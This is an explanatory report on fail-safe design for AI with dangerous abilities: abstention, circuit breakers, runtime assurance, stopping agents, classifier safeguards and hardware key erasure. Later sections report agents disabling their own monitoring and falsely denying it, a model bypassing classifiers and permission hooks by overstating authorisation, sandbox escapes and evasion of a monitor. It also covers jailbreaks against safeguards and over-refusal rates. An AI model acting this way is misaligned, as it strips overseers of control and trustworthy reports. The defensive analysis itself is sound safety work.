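A system can check how sure the model is of its answer, instead of scoring the input, and abstain (decline to answer) when the model isn't sure enough. Models have not been good at this unaided. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models from mid-2025 on questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activations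 often differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, although the models answer anyway. A separate program might be able to use that difference.

Conformal prediction adds a mathematical guarantee. For multiple-choice questions and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a set of calibration questions with known answers. The score for each question is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
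2. The developer sorts the scores and picks a threshold. With 99 questions, this is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new question, the system keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, so the set of answers the system keeps includes the correct one at least 90% of the time. The system can use this set as a switch, acting on the answer if only one is left and handing the question to a person if there are several.

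The proof holds however good or bad the model is, which makes it unusually strong for this field. But it requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new one must be so alike statistically that their order carries no information. This assumption fails under abnormal conditions.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 100 requests in 10 million are abnormal, the system could misjudge all 100 without noticeably changing its overall score.

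Even changes that seem harmless can break exchangeability. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same and varied only the compression and the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Eight small models met the 90% target on a hard general-knowledge test when they ran under the same settings used for calibration. When the settings differed, the correct answer was in the set only 64% of the time on average, and 51% in the worst case. The hospital's IT department could therefore void the guarantee by compressing its model, without anyone noticing.

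One remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting and use the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this restores the guarantee for all the settings in the list. However, it also produces larger sets of answers, which leave people with more questions to deal with. The guarantee does not cover settings missing from the list.

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) studied a more worrying failure. They calibrated models answering alone, then showed them a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The share of prediction sets containing the correct answer fell from 90% to 74%. For the least certain questions that the guarantee had still covered, it fell from 87% to 47%.

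In the paper's illustrative example, the threshold keeps any answer with a probability of at least 0.42. Alone, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. Under pressure from the others, the correct answer drops to 0.25 and a wrong one rises to 0.70. Only the wrong answer is left, so the system acts on it without asking anyone. Among the questions where pressure changed the answer from right to wrong, a combination of four models acted on the wrong answer without asking 12% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest single model, which has 32 billion weights. A switch that relies on low confidence fails open in these cases because the abnormal input has made the model more confident.

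Researchers have proposed fixes for some kinds of shift. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new prompts. This can help when the topics change, but it doesn't solve the problem Hu and Su found, because the questions stayed the same while the model's behaviour changed. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the system according to feedback on its answers. Its error bound tightens as rounds accumulate, so it gives little assurance about the first abnormal input, which a fail-safe design has to catch.

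Low confidence has to be measured in more than one way. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates wrong answers to sensible questions from answers to questions that have no answer, and finds that one score cannot keep both kinds of error within bounds. A garbled log file can cause a system to make either kind of error.

### Circuit breakers inside the model

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built the switch into the model itself. They reasoned that people can ask for something harmful in endless ways, but the internal processing that produces a harmful answer should be similar however the request is made. A model trained to disrupt that processing would not need a list of bad requests.

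They trained a small set of extra weights on harmful and harmless text. Let *h* be the original model's activations on a piece of text and *h*′ the new model's. The training reduces two quantities:

- on harmful text, max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), which pushes the new activations to at least a right angle from the old ones;
- on harmless text, the distance between *h* and *h*′, which keeps the model's normal behaviour.

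Once the model starts a harmful answer, its activations no longer produce useful text, and the output breaks down. Zou and colleagues started an answer for the model with the opening of some bomb-making instructions, and its activations changed sharply before it had written any words itself.

After the training, an 8-billion-weight Llama model answered 3.8% of harmful requests across ten test conditions, down from 38.1%. Most of these conditions were attacks absent from the training. The model's general ability fell by less than one percentage point. The main drawback was that it refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real conversations, up from 2.2%. Protection was also weaker for kinds of harm unlike the training examples, and Zou and colleagues make their claims only for single exchanges, not long conversations.

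They also tried leaving the activations unchanged and having a small classifier read them, stopping the output at the first sign of harm. On a smaller group of tests, this version let through 6.8% of harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for scrambling and 32.6% for the unprotected model. The attackers in these tests did not know about the classifier, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

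An electrical circuit breaker trips when the current, which is itself the hazard, is too high. The version for language models trips when activations resemble those of certain training examples, so an attacker can look for harmful answers that produce different activations. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, did so within weeks. In the original tests, an attack that directly adjusts the numbers representing the input text succeeded 9.6% of the time on the Llama model. Schwinn raised this to 100% with a few simple changes. Such an attack needs access to the model's internals, so it matters most for open-weight models, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over directly to more realistic attacks.

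O'Brien and colleagues found that harmless retraining can undo circuit breaking, which is a more serious problem for fail-safe design. Circuit breakers are still useful as an extra layer on a developer's own servers, where outsiders can't change the weights or activations. But they do not serve as a weak link, because the capability still works after they fail.

### A simple controller in reserve

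In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system compared the aircraft's path with the terrain and took over when almost no room was left, so it did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

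Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. The high-performance controller can be a pilot or a neural network.

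The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. The safe envelope is therefore the set of states from which the backup can still prevent harm. For a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall, with brakes that slow it at a rate *b*, the condition is

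*v*² / (2*b*) ≤ *d*

The car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor can let the main controller keep driving at 30 metres but must have taken over by 25.

If the formula is right, the car will not hit the wall whatever the main controller does, even if it does something nobody anticipated. This is close to Sandia's argument. Runtime assurance still needs a detector, but it checks measured speed and distance against known physics instead of judging whether an input looks odd. The guarantee depends on the sensors, the brakes and the model of the car's motion. According to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), the trusted computing base of the original Simplex design includes both the backup controller and the module that switches between the main and backup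 controllers.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They limit the model's authority instead of trying to verify the model. It advises on what to do, while components that engineers can check keep control of the machine. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such ideas to a language model that works only with software as an open question.

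### An envelope for an agent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose the hospital lets an agent find flaws in its pump software, write fixes and install them. There is no formula for how much this agent would still do between being told to stop and stopping.

The closest equivalent to an envelope is a list of permissions. Ordinary software can check that the agent reads only certain files and never contacts the pumps during working hours. Such rules are as easy to verify as a speed limit, but they cover only harms that someone anticipated. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that an agent's possible failures are open-ended and that designers cannot list them in advance. An agent allowed to send email could give the wrong person a full description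 of an unrepaired flaw without breaking any rule.

Using a language model as the monitor allows broader rules but loses the simplicity that made Simplex trustworthy. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier Tax*, using simulated airline and shop bookings and models of 9 and 20 billion weights. In the most protected design, a verifier checked each action against the company's rules before the agent could carry it out. It intercepted rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of cases, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, they finished the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. In many of the violations, agents invented a customer's identity details to get past a login check.

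Two features of the experiment would be serious faults in a fail-safe design. The same model served as both agent and verifier, so the two were likely to miss the same errors. And if the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. Sah and colleagues chose this rule to keep the simulation moving, and they counted the resulting violations. A hospital that copied the rule would have a monitor that fails open on the third rejection.

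### Where can an agent safely stop?

A backup controller also needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can stop, and Hobbs and colleagues note that an aircraft, which can't stop in flight, may circle in a safe place. Suppose the alarm goes off when the hospital's agent has updated 40 of 100 pumps and is halfway through the next. If everything stops at once, that pump may not work at all, and nurses will be using two versions of the software without knowing it.

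*The Law of Stop* compares several kinds of machine. Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing a button, and doing so is nearly always safe. A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order, because the running process keeps the heat and pressure under control. A train's emergency stop has to account for other trains on the line. An agent can have all of these problems at once. Its work may be spread over several companies' computers, so halting one part may leave others running, and stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done. It may also recognise the stop mechanism and find a way around it.

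*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives one of the more concrete descriptions of a safe state. An interrupted agent should make no further changes, hold or cancel pending actions, record where it stopped, report that it has paused, and resume only when someone explicitly confirms. This is a sensible default, but it relies on the agent to obey. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six capable models on web tasks and found that they often kept acting on outdated assumptions after an interruption, so it is safer for the software around the agent to cut off its tools.

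Pausing an agent does not undo what it has already done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes reversing an agent's actions in the ability to interrupt it, and makes whoever controls the computers where the agent runs responsible for this. Few systems can do it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it found, and the ability to undo outside effects such as payments or deletions rarer still.

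Going back to an earlier saved state has traps of its own:

- Deleting steps from the agent's conversation leaves its file changes in place. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that saved copies of the whole system restored files where rewinding the conversation had failed.
- Traces of the abandoned work can survive in a server's cache. In 25 of 63 cases reported in the same paper, they changed a later decision that they should not have affected.
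- A restored agent may repeat what it has already done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that it can send the same payment twice unless a separate record shows which actions have gone out.

Each time *SafeHarness* (2026) confirms an attack, it restores the last saved state and removes some of the agent's privileges. It returns some of them after a run of safe actions, five in its example. This prevents a false alarm from permanently restricting the agent, which matters because there will be many false alarms. But it also means an attacker can regain privileges by behaving safely for five steps. A strong link stays locked after one wrong event for this reason. For a dangerous ability such as flaw-finding, it would be better to restore the other privileges automatically and leave that one off until a person has reviewed the incident.

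A more promising approach is to arrange the work so that stopping is harmless for as long as possible. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a staging buffer, which holds an agent's external actions until they have been checked, and reports that it reduced irreversible mistakes. The hospital's agent could prepare all 100 updates in such a buffer before installing any. If an alarm stopped it during preparation, the hospital would lose only the preparation work, and the pumps would keep running their old software.

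The installation still has to happen at some point, and an agent that needs to see how one repaired pump behaves before it repairs the next cannot hold back every change. For that part of the job, the hospital's engineers would have to decide beforehand which half-finished states are safe for patients, and have the agent move only from one of these states to the next.

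## What happens when the safeguards now in use fail?

Most of the designs described so far are research prototypes. Companies that sell access to the strongest closed models leave the dangerous abilities in the model and put layers of protection around it. If the hospital rents its model from one of these companies, up to five kinds of layer stand between the flaw-finding ability and someone who would misuse it:

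- *Refusal training* teaches the model to turn down harmful requests.
- *Classifiers*, usually smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and can block them.
- *Account vetting* reserves some abilities for customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked.
- *Sandboxes* are isolated computing environments that limit which files and networks an agent can reach.
- *Monitoring* means that software or staff review what a model has done, often after the event.

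The table shows what happens to the dangerous ability if one layer goes wrong and no other layer steps in:

| Layer | Fault | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model does not recognise a harmful request | Available |
| Classifier | Misses a harmful request | Available |
| Classifier | Flags a harmless request | Unavailable for that request |
| Classifier | Crashes or gives no verdict | Depends on the software around it |
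| Account vetting | Cannot confirm who a customer is | Unavailable, if the company denies access by default |
| Account vetting | A thief uses an approved account | Available |
| Sandbox | Has a hole in it | Available outside the sandbox |
| Monitoring | Stops, or overlooks something | Available |

Most of these faults leave the ability available, because the model never loses it.

### Two classifiers in a row

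Refusal training has weak points, and a more capable model is not necessarily better at refusing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also slightly more likely than one of them, Opus 5, to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check.

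Classifiers give the company a second chance to stop a request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains them. The developers write a "constitution" that defines harmful and permitted content, and use it to generate a large set of artificial examples for the classifiers to learn from. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) present a cheaper and stronger version, which works in three steps:

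1. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, scores every exchange while the model is writing. It costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed the activations.
2. If the score passes a low threshold, a separate classifier reads the whole exchange. In a month of real traffic, about 5.5% of it reached this step.
3. The software combines the two scores as *z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier) and blocks the exchange if *z* is too high.

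The second classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it reduces false alarms but can't make up for the probe's misses. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low. If the probe flagged 99% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier caught 95% of those, the system would catch 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two tiers for biology, with a quick first classifier that only decides whether the topic is biology.

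### The published failure rates

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version of the system. The attackers looked for a single technique that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

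| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a row | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system did best, but one vulnerability is too few to compare rates with much confidence. If it had been no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between some rounds. No attacker in the paid programme found a technique that worked on all eight questions for either of the last two systems, but experts working outside it found such techniques for the third system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

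A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests, and nearly all of them are probably mistakes. This is still a large improvement on the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier version.

Classifiers that cover more subjects interrupt more work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards intervened in just under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable to a refusal rate of 0.05% per request, because a session can contain many requests. At that rate, a session of 100 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one refusal, assuming refusals are independent.

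Anthropic deliberately chose to have many false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers also block a wide band of requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them is likely to reach only routine security work. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company has since narrowed the band, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring subjects such as virology.

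*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the newest figures, from November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop can't confirm this, because either a more accurate classifier or a more lenient one would block fewer requests.

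### Falling back to a weaker model

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user. This applies to requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to suspected attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to the newer Opus 5 for biology.

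Fallback gives the hospital much of what it needs, because it makes the strongest version of the dangerous ability unavailable while the summaries of patient notes continue. A false alarm also does less damage when it triggers fallback than when it triggers a refusal. The newsletter Natural 20 reports that when developers connect their own software to Fable 5, flagged requests are refused unless the developers have set up fallback.

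The fallback model has to be weak enough to be safe. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing attack code. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in the same tests because its classifiers kept switching to that model. But Opus 4.8 is also capable, and the blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. No one can verify Opus 4.8 the way engineers can verify the simple backup controller in a Simplex design.

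The switch also lowers performance on ordinary work. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### When no verdict arrives

Fallback begins when a classifier does its job and flags something. A classifier can also crash, time out or lose its connection to the model, and the result then depends on how the company wrote the rule for choosing a model:

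- use the strong model *unless* a classifier has flagged the request; or
- use the strong model *only if* a classifier has cleared the request.

The two rules give the same results while the classifier works, but when it stops working, the first fails open and the second fails closed. Huang and Singh's masked experts follow the second rule, since they deny access when a record is missing.

Anthropic's announcements of Fable 5's launch and return to service describe what happens when a classifier raises a flag, but not what happens when it returns no verdict. Cunningham and colleagues do not cover this either in their description of the production system or in their short account of OpenAI's two tiers. A company could explain it in one sentence without helping an attacker much, and could prove the answer by switching off a classifier in a test.

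Falling back to a somewhat weaker model makes the second rule practical. Customers could use that model during an hour-long classifier outage. Otherwise, the outage would shut down the whole service, and the company would be under pressure to let requests through unchecked. Fallback would work only if the classifier's failure did not also take down the weaker model.

### One model sold in two versions

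Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply through a verification programme.

The public version therefore contains everything the restricted one does. The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had identical weights. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 built working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser's code in 245 of 250 trials. Only the safeguards keep Fable customers from using that ability, so a wrong entry in an account record could give a customer access to it. Developers could delete the ability from the public version if they had trained the model with removable modules, but researchers have tried this only on far smaller models.

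Access tiers help match a model's abilities to its users. The hospital's security team could apply for Mythos, while the contractor drafts letters with Fable. The hospital might not need direct access to Mythos. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws. The product limits them to that one defensive task instead of giving them an open-ended conversation with the model.

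For everyone else, the limit depends on the form of the code. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which machines run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule is easy to apply, but it would block a search for flaws in the software of the hospital's oldest pumps if their maker had lost the source code.

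Account checks failed closed in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. People made this decision under a legal order, so it doesn't show what the software would do if the identity service broke. It does show whom failing closed can harm, since the customers who lost Mythos 5 included teams defending important software.

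### Agents that weaken their own safeguards

A capable agent may also be able to change the safeguards meant for agents. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and one of them later falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were doing internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not class the cases among its most severe.

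Whatever the agents' reasons, the cases show two unsafe defaults. The agents had enough access to alter the system monitoring them, and weakening it evidently did not stop them from working. Just as a train's brakes come on when the air pressure drops, an agent's tools could be designed to stop working when they no longer receive a regular signal from a monitor that the agent has no permission to change.

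Anthropic found similar behaviour when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, which are small programs that check an action before it goes ahead. It sometimes did so by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and the aim was always to finish the user's task. However, a rate of 0.01% would still mean 1,000 cases in 10 million completions, and the figure includes only what the monitoring caught.

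A hook that breaks and blocks everything has failed closed, which is normally the right result, but an agent trying to finish a job may look for a way around it. A strong link doesn't have this problem because it guards against hazards such as fire, which can't search for another way into the exclusion region.

Monitoring also misses things when it is working normally. In a test called LinuxArena, another Claude model monitored Mythos 5.1 as it attempted hidden tasks. Mythos 5.1 completed the tasks without alerting the monitor in 13.9% of attempts, or 22% with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

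### Taking away the connection

In the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

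Removing a model's access to a system limits what it can do without relying on a classifier or monitor to recognise a bad action. A model on a computer with no route to the internet can't change a website, however it interprets its instructions. Withholding a credential, such as a password or access key, works in the same way. If a hospital's agent prepares pump updates but has no login for the pump network, a garbled log file can't cause it to install them. An engineer would install them instead.

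The connection or credential has to be truly absent. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Pogorelec also reports that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 showed much more restraint, but a stronger sandbox would protect the hospital even from a model that showed none.

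Removing a model's connection stops it from acting through that connection but doesn't remove its knowledge, so it can still write an attack program for a person to carry out of the room. Isolation is therefore better at preventing an agent's accidents than at preventing deliberate misuse by the people who read its answers. It also rules out any job that needs the connection, so companies can't use it for most of what they sell.

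### How the layers do on the four tests

Refusals, classifiers and monitoring do not keep a capability off by default. Account vetting does slightly better, since Mythos requires an approval that most customers never get, but Fable customers use the same weights. A missing connection or credential does keep the capability off by default.

Any of these layers can fail while the ability it guards still works. The classifier and the model are separate programs, so the model can keep running after the classifier has stopped. Even the probe, which reads the model's own activations, can fail without affecting the model. A company could fix this without new research by making it impossible to deliver the strong model's answers until a valid verdict arrives.

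Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, which is some evidence that the probe and the classifier fail independently. The next step in the argument is to determine whether this evidence is strong enough to justify multiplying their failure rates.

The evidence for classifiers comes almost entirely from trials. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of attacks on Fable 5 in an outside programme had not produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. No one can explain why a classifier must catch a request unlike any it has processed before. Anthropic doesn't claim that one will, and says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible.

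### Layers that can change quickly

Anthropic's stated goal is to make attacks take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. On this view, being able to repair a layer quickly matters more than ensuring that it never fails. Retraining a small classifier takes far less time than retraining a large model, and the company can switch every customer to the new classifier at once.

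The events of June 2026 support much of this case. The government issued its order after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The repair took about two weeks.

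Some changes are faster. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a safeguard that secretly made Fable 5 less helpful with building advanced AI models. After customers objected, Anthropic replaced it with the visible fallback within 48 hours. The company has also promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most dangerous jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A response within hours is therefore plausible, but the repairs described here took days or weeks.

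A layer that can be changed quickly can also be loosened quickly when customers complain, while a capacitor's melting point stays fixed. Reducing Fable's biology and cybersecurity blocks made the model more useful and may not have made it less safe, but each reduction could have introduced a mistake.

Repairing safeguards quickly helps most when harm builds up gradually. If criminals use a new technique to attack one company after another, a repair on the second day protects most of the targets. But a repair comes too late for a hospital whose agent has already installed faulty software on its pumps, or once someone has obtained usable instructions for making a pathogen. A single failure can cause this kind of harm, so the layers of safeguards have to prevent it before anyone knows there is a flaw to repair.

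## Can tamper-responding hardware disable a model?

An attacker who ruins a self-destructing model can load another copy of the weights and try again. The developer can prevent this by encrypting every copy and keeping the only key in a device that can erase it. One such device is a hardware security module, a small sealed computer that erases its keys when its sensors detect that someone is opening it or that its voltage or temperature is abnormal. Banks use these modules to process card PINs. Once the key is erased, none of the attacker's encrypted copies can run.

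Tamper-responding hardware is the closest measure AI developers have to a warhead's weak link. The model can't work without the cryptographic key, which fails early and which nobody can repair.

### Erasing a key

The main American standard for these modules is FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets out its four levels and takes the detailed requirements from an international standard. The physical requirements, as the chipmaker AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and the testing company atsec (2019) summarise them, become stricter at each level:

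| Level | If someone opens the module | If voltage or temperature is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special protection | No requirement |
| 2 | Visible signs of tampering | No requirement |
| 3 | Opening a cover or door erases unprotected keys at once | Built-in protection, or testing |
| 4 | Sensors cover the whole enclosure | Built-in protection, including against faults that an attacker induces |

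ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012) defines the two options at Level 3. Environmental failure protection uses features that guard the module's secrets outside its normal operating range. Environmental failure testing uses methods that give "reasonable assurance" that such conditions won't expose the secrets. Level 4 accepts only protection, much as Sandia's engineers preferred built-in safety to safety inferred from trials. According to AMD, both options cover accidental abnormal conditions as well as those an attacker creates.

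IBM designed its 4770 module for Level 4 of the previous version of the standard. When the module detects tampering, it destroys its secrets and becomes permanently inoperable. This protection is active from the day the module leaves the factory.

The module has to erase the key before an attacker can read it, which gives another version of Sandia's thermal race:

*t*(erase) < *t*(read)

In a fire, the module easily responds in time. According to IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor*, a page about the older 4765 card, the card disables itself above about 90°C. If the sensor failed, the fire would destroy the memory that holds the key, so the outcome would still be safe. Power cuts are also safe, because the 4765 holds its keys in memory that loses them without power. That memory needs a battery even when the card is on a shelf.

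A fine drill is harder to defend against, because the sensors have to detect it before it reaches the memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of secure AI chips, suggests an enclosure that would depend less on detection. It uses a physically unclonable function, a component with tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce. The device would measure its own enclosure and calculate the key from that measurement. Drilling would change the measurement, so the device would calculate the wrong key. This is even more like a melting capacitor, because the damage itself removes the key. An attacker could still try to read the key while the device was using it.

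### From a key to a model

A developer could use such a module to protect the hospital's model like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key, *K*, and deletes the unencrypted copies.
2. The security module stores *K*.
3. When the hospital's server starts, its AI chip sends the module a signed report that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded.
4. The module compares the report with a list of approved chips and software. If they match, it sends *K* in a form that only that chip can decrypt. If they don't match, or no report arrives, it sends nothing.
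5. The chip decrypts the weights in its own protected memory and runs the model.
6. If the module's sensors detect tampering, it erases *K*.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, while the key takes up 32 bytes. Wiping the weights would mean finding every disk and backup, but erasing the key disables all the encrypted copies at once. Nobody could recover the key by guessing, because there are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible keys. This guarantee is far stronger than any from the traps in a model's weights, but it assumes that the cipher is sound, that *K* was random, and that no other copy of *K* or of the unencrypted weights exists.

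The sixth step also leaves a gap, because a chip that has already decrypted the weights can keep running them after the module has erased *K*. The chip therefore needs its own tamper response, or software that clears its memory if the module's regular signal stops.

Erasing *K* would stop the model from summarizing patient notes as well as from finding flaws. If the developer had trained the model with removable modules, as Roland and colleagues did, it could encrypt the flaw-finding part with a separate key. Tampering would then disable only the dangerous ability. The experiments with removable modules did not include encryption, so this combination is untested.

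### Checking what a chip is running

The signed report in the third step is called remote attestation. As the chip starts up, it calculates a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. It signs these fingerprints, along with a fresh random number from the module, using a private key built into the hardware. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. If someone has changed even one line of the software, the fingerprint is different and the module withholds *K*.

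Attestation would fix a weakness in several of the locks described earlier. If an administrator edited the software that sets the mask on Huang and Singh's private experts, the software would no longer match the approved list, and the model would not start. The trusted computing base would then depend less on the hospital's administrators and more on the chip's manufacturer and whoever maintains the list.

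The approved software could also check the fingerprint of the weights. Retraining the model on the contractor's appointment letters could still damage its refusals, but the retrained version would not run until someone had tested and approved it.

However, attestation only identifies software and doesn't show whether it is safe. If an approved program has a bug that gives every user the flaw-finding ability, its fingerprint still matches and the program still receives the key.

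Confidential computing protects the weights after the key has arrived. Normally, the computer that houses an AI chip, called the host, can read the chip's memory, so an administrator could copy the decrypted weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this, in which the chip receives the weights encrypted, blocks the host's access to its memory before decrypting them, and encrypts any results before restoring access.

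This would also help with the secret rearrangement that El Feghali and colleagues proposed for open weights. If unlocking happened only inside a protected chip, a customer could use the private model without being able to save an unlocked copy.

Commercial AI chips don't yet provide all of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so the processor must also be trustworthy. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes this dependence. Attackers may also be able to leak the weights by combining individually permitted operations, and current chips have no mechanism to stop them.

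A more basic problem for a fail-safe design is that manufacturers of the chips that hold the decrypted weights exclude physical attacks from their security claims. The separate security module may erase its key when someone starts drilling into it, but an attacker would do better to leave the module alone and attack the chip with the weights.

### The SL5 Standard

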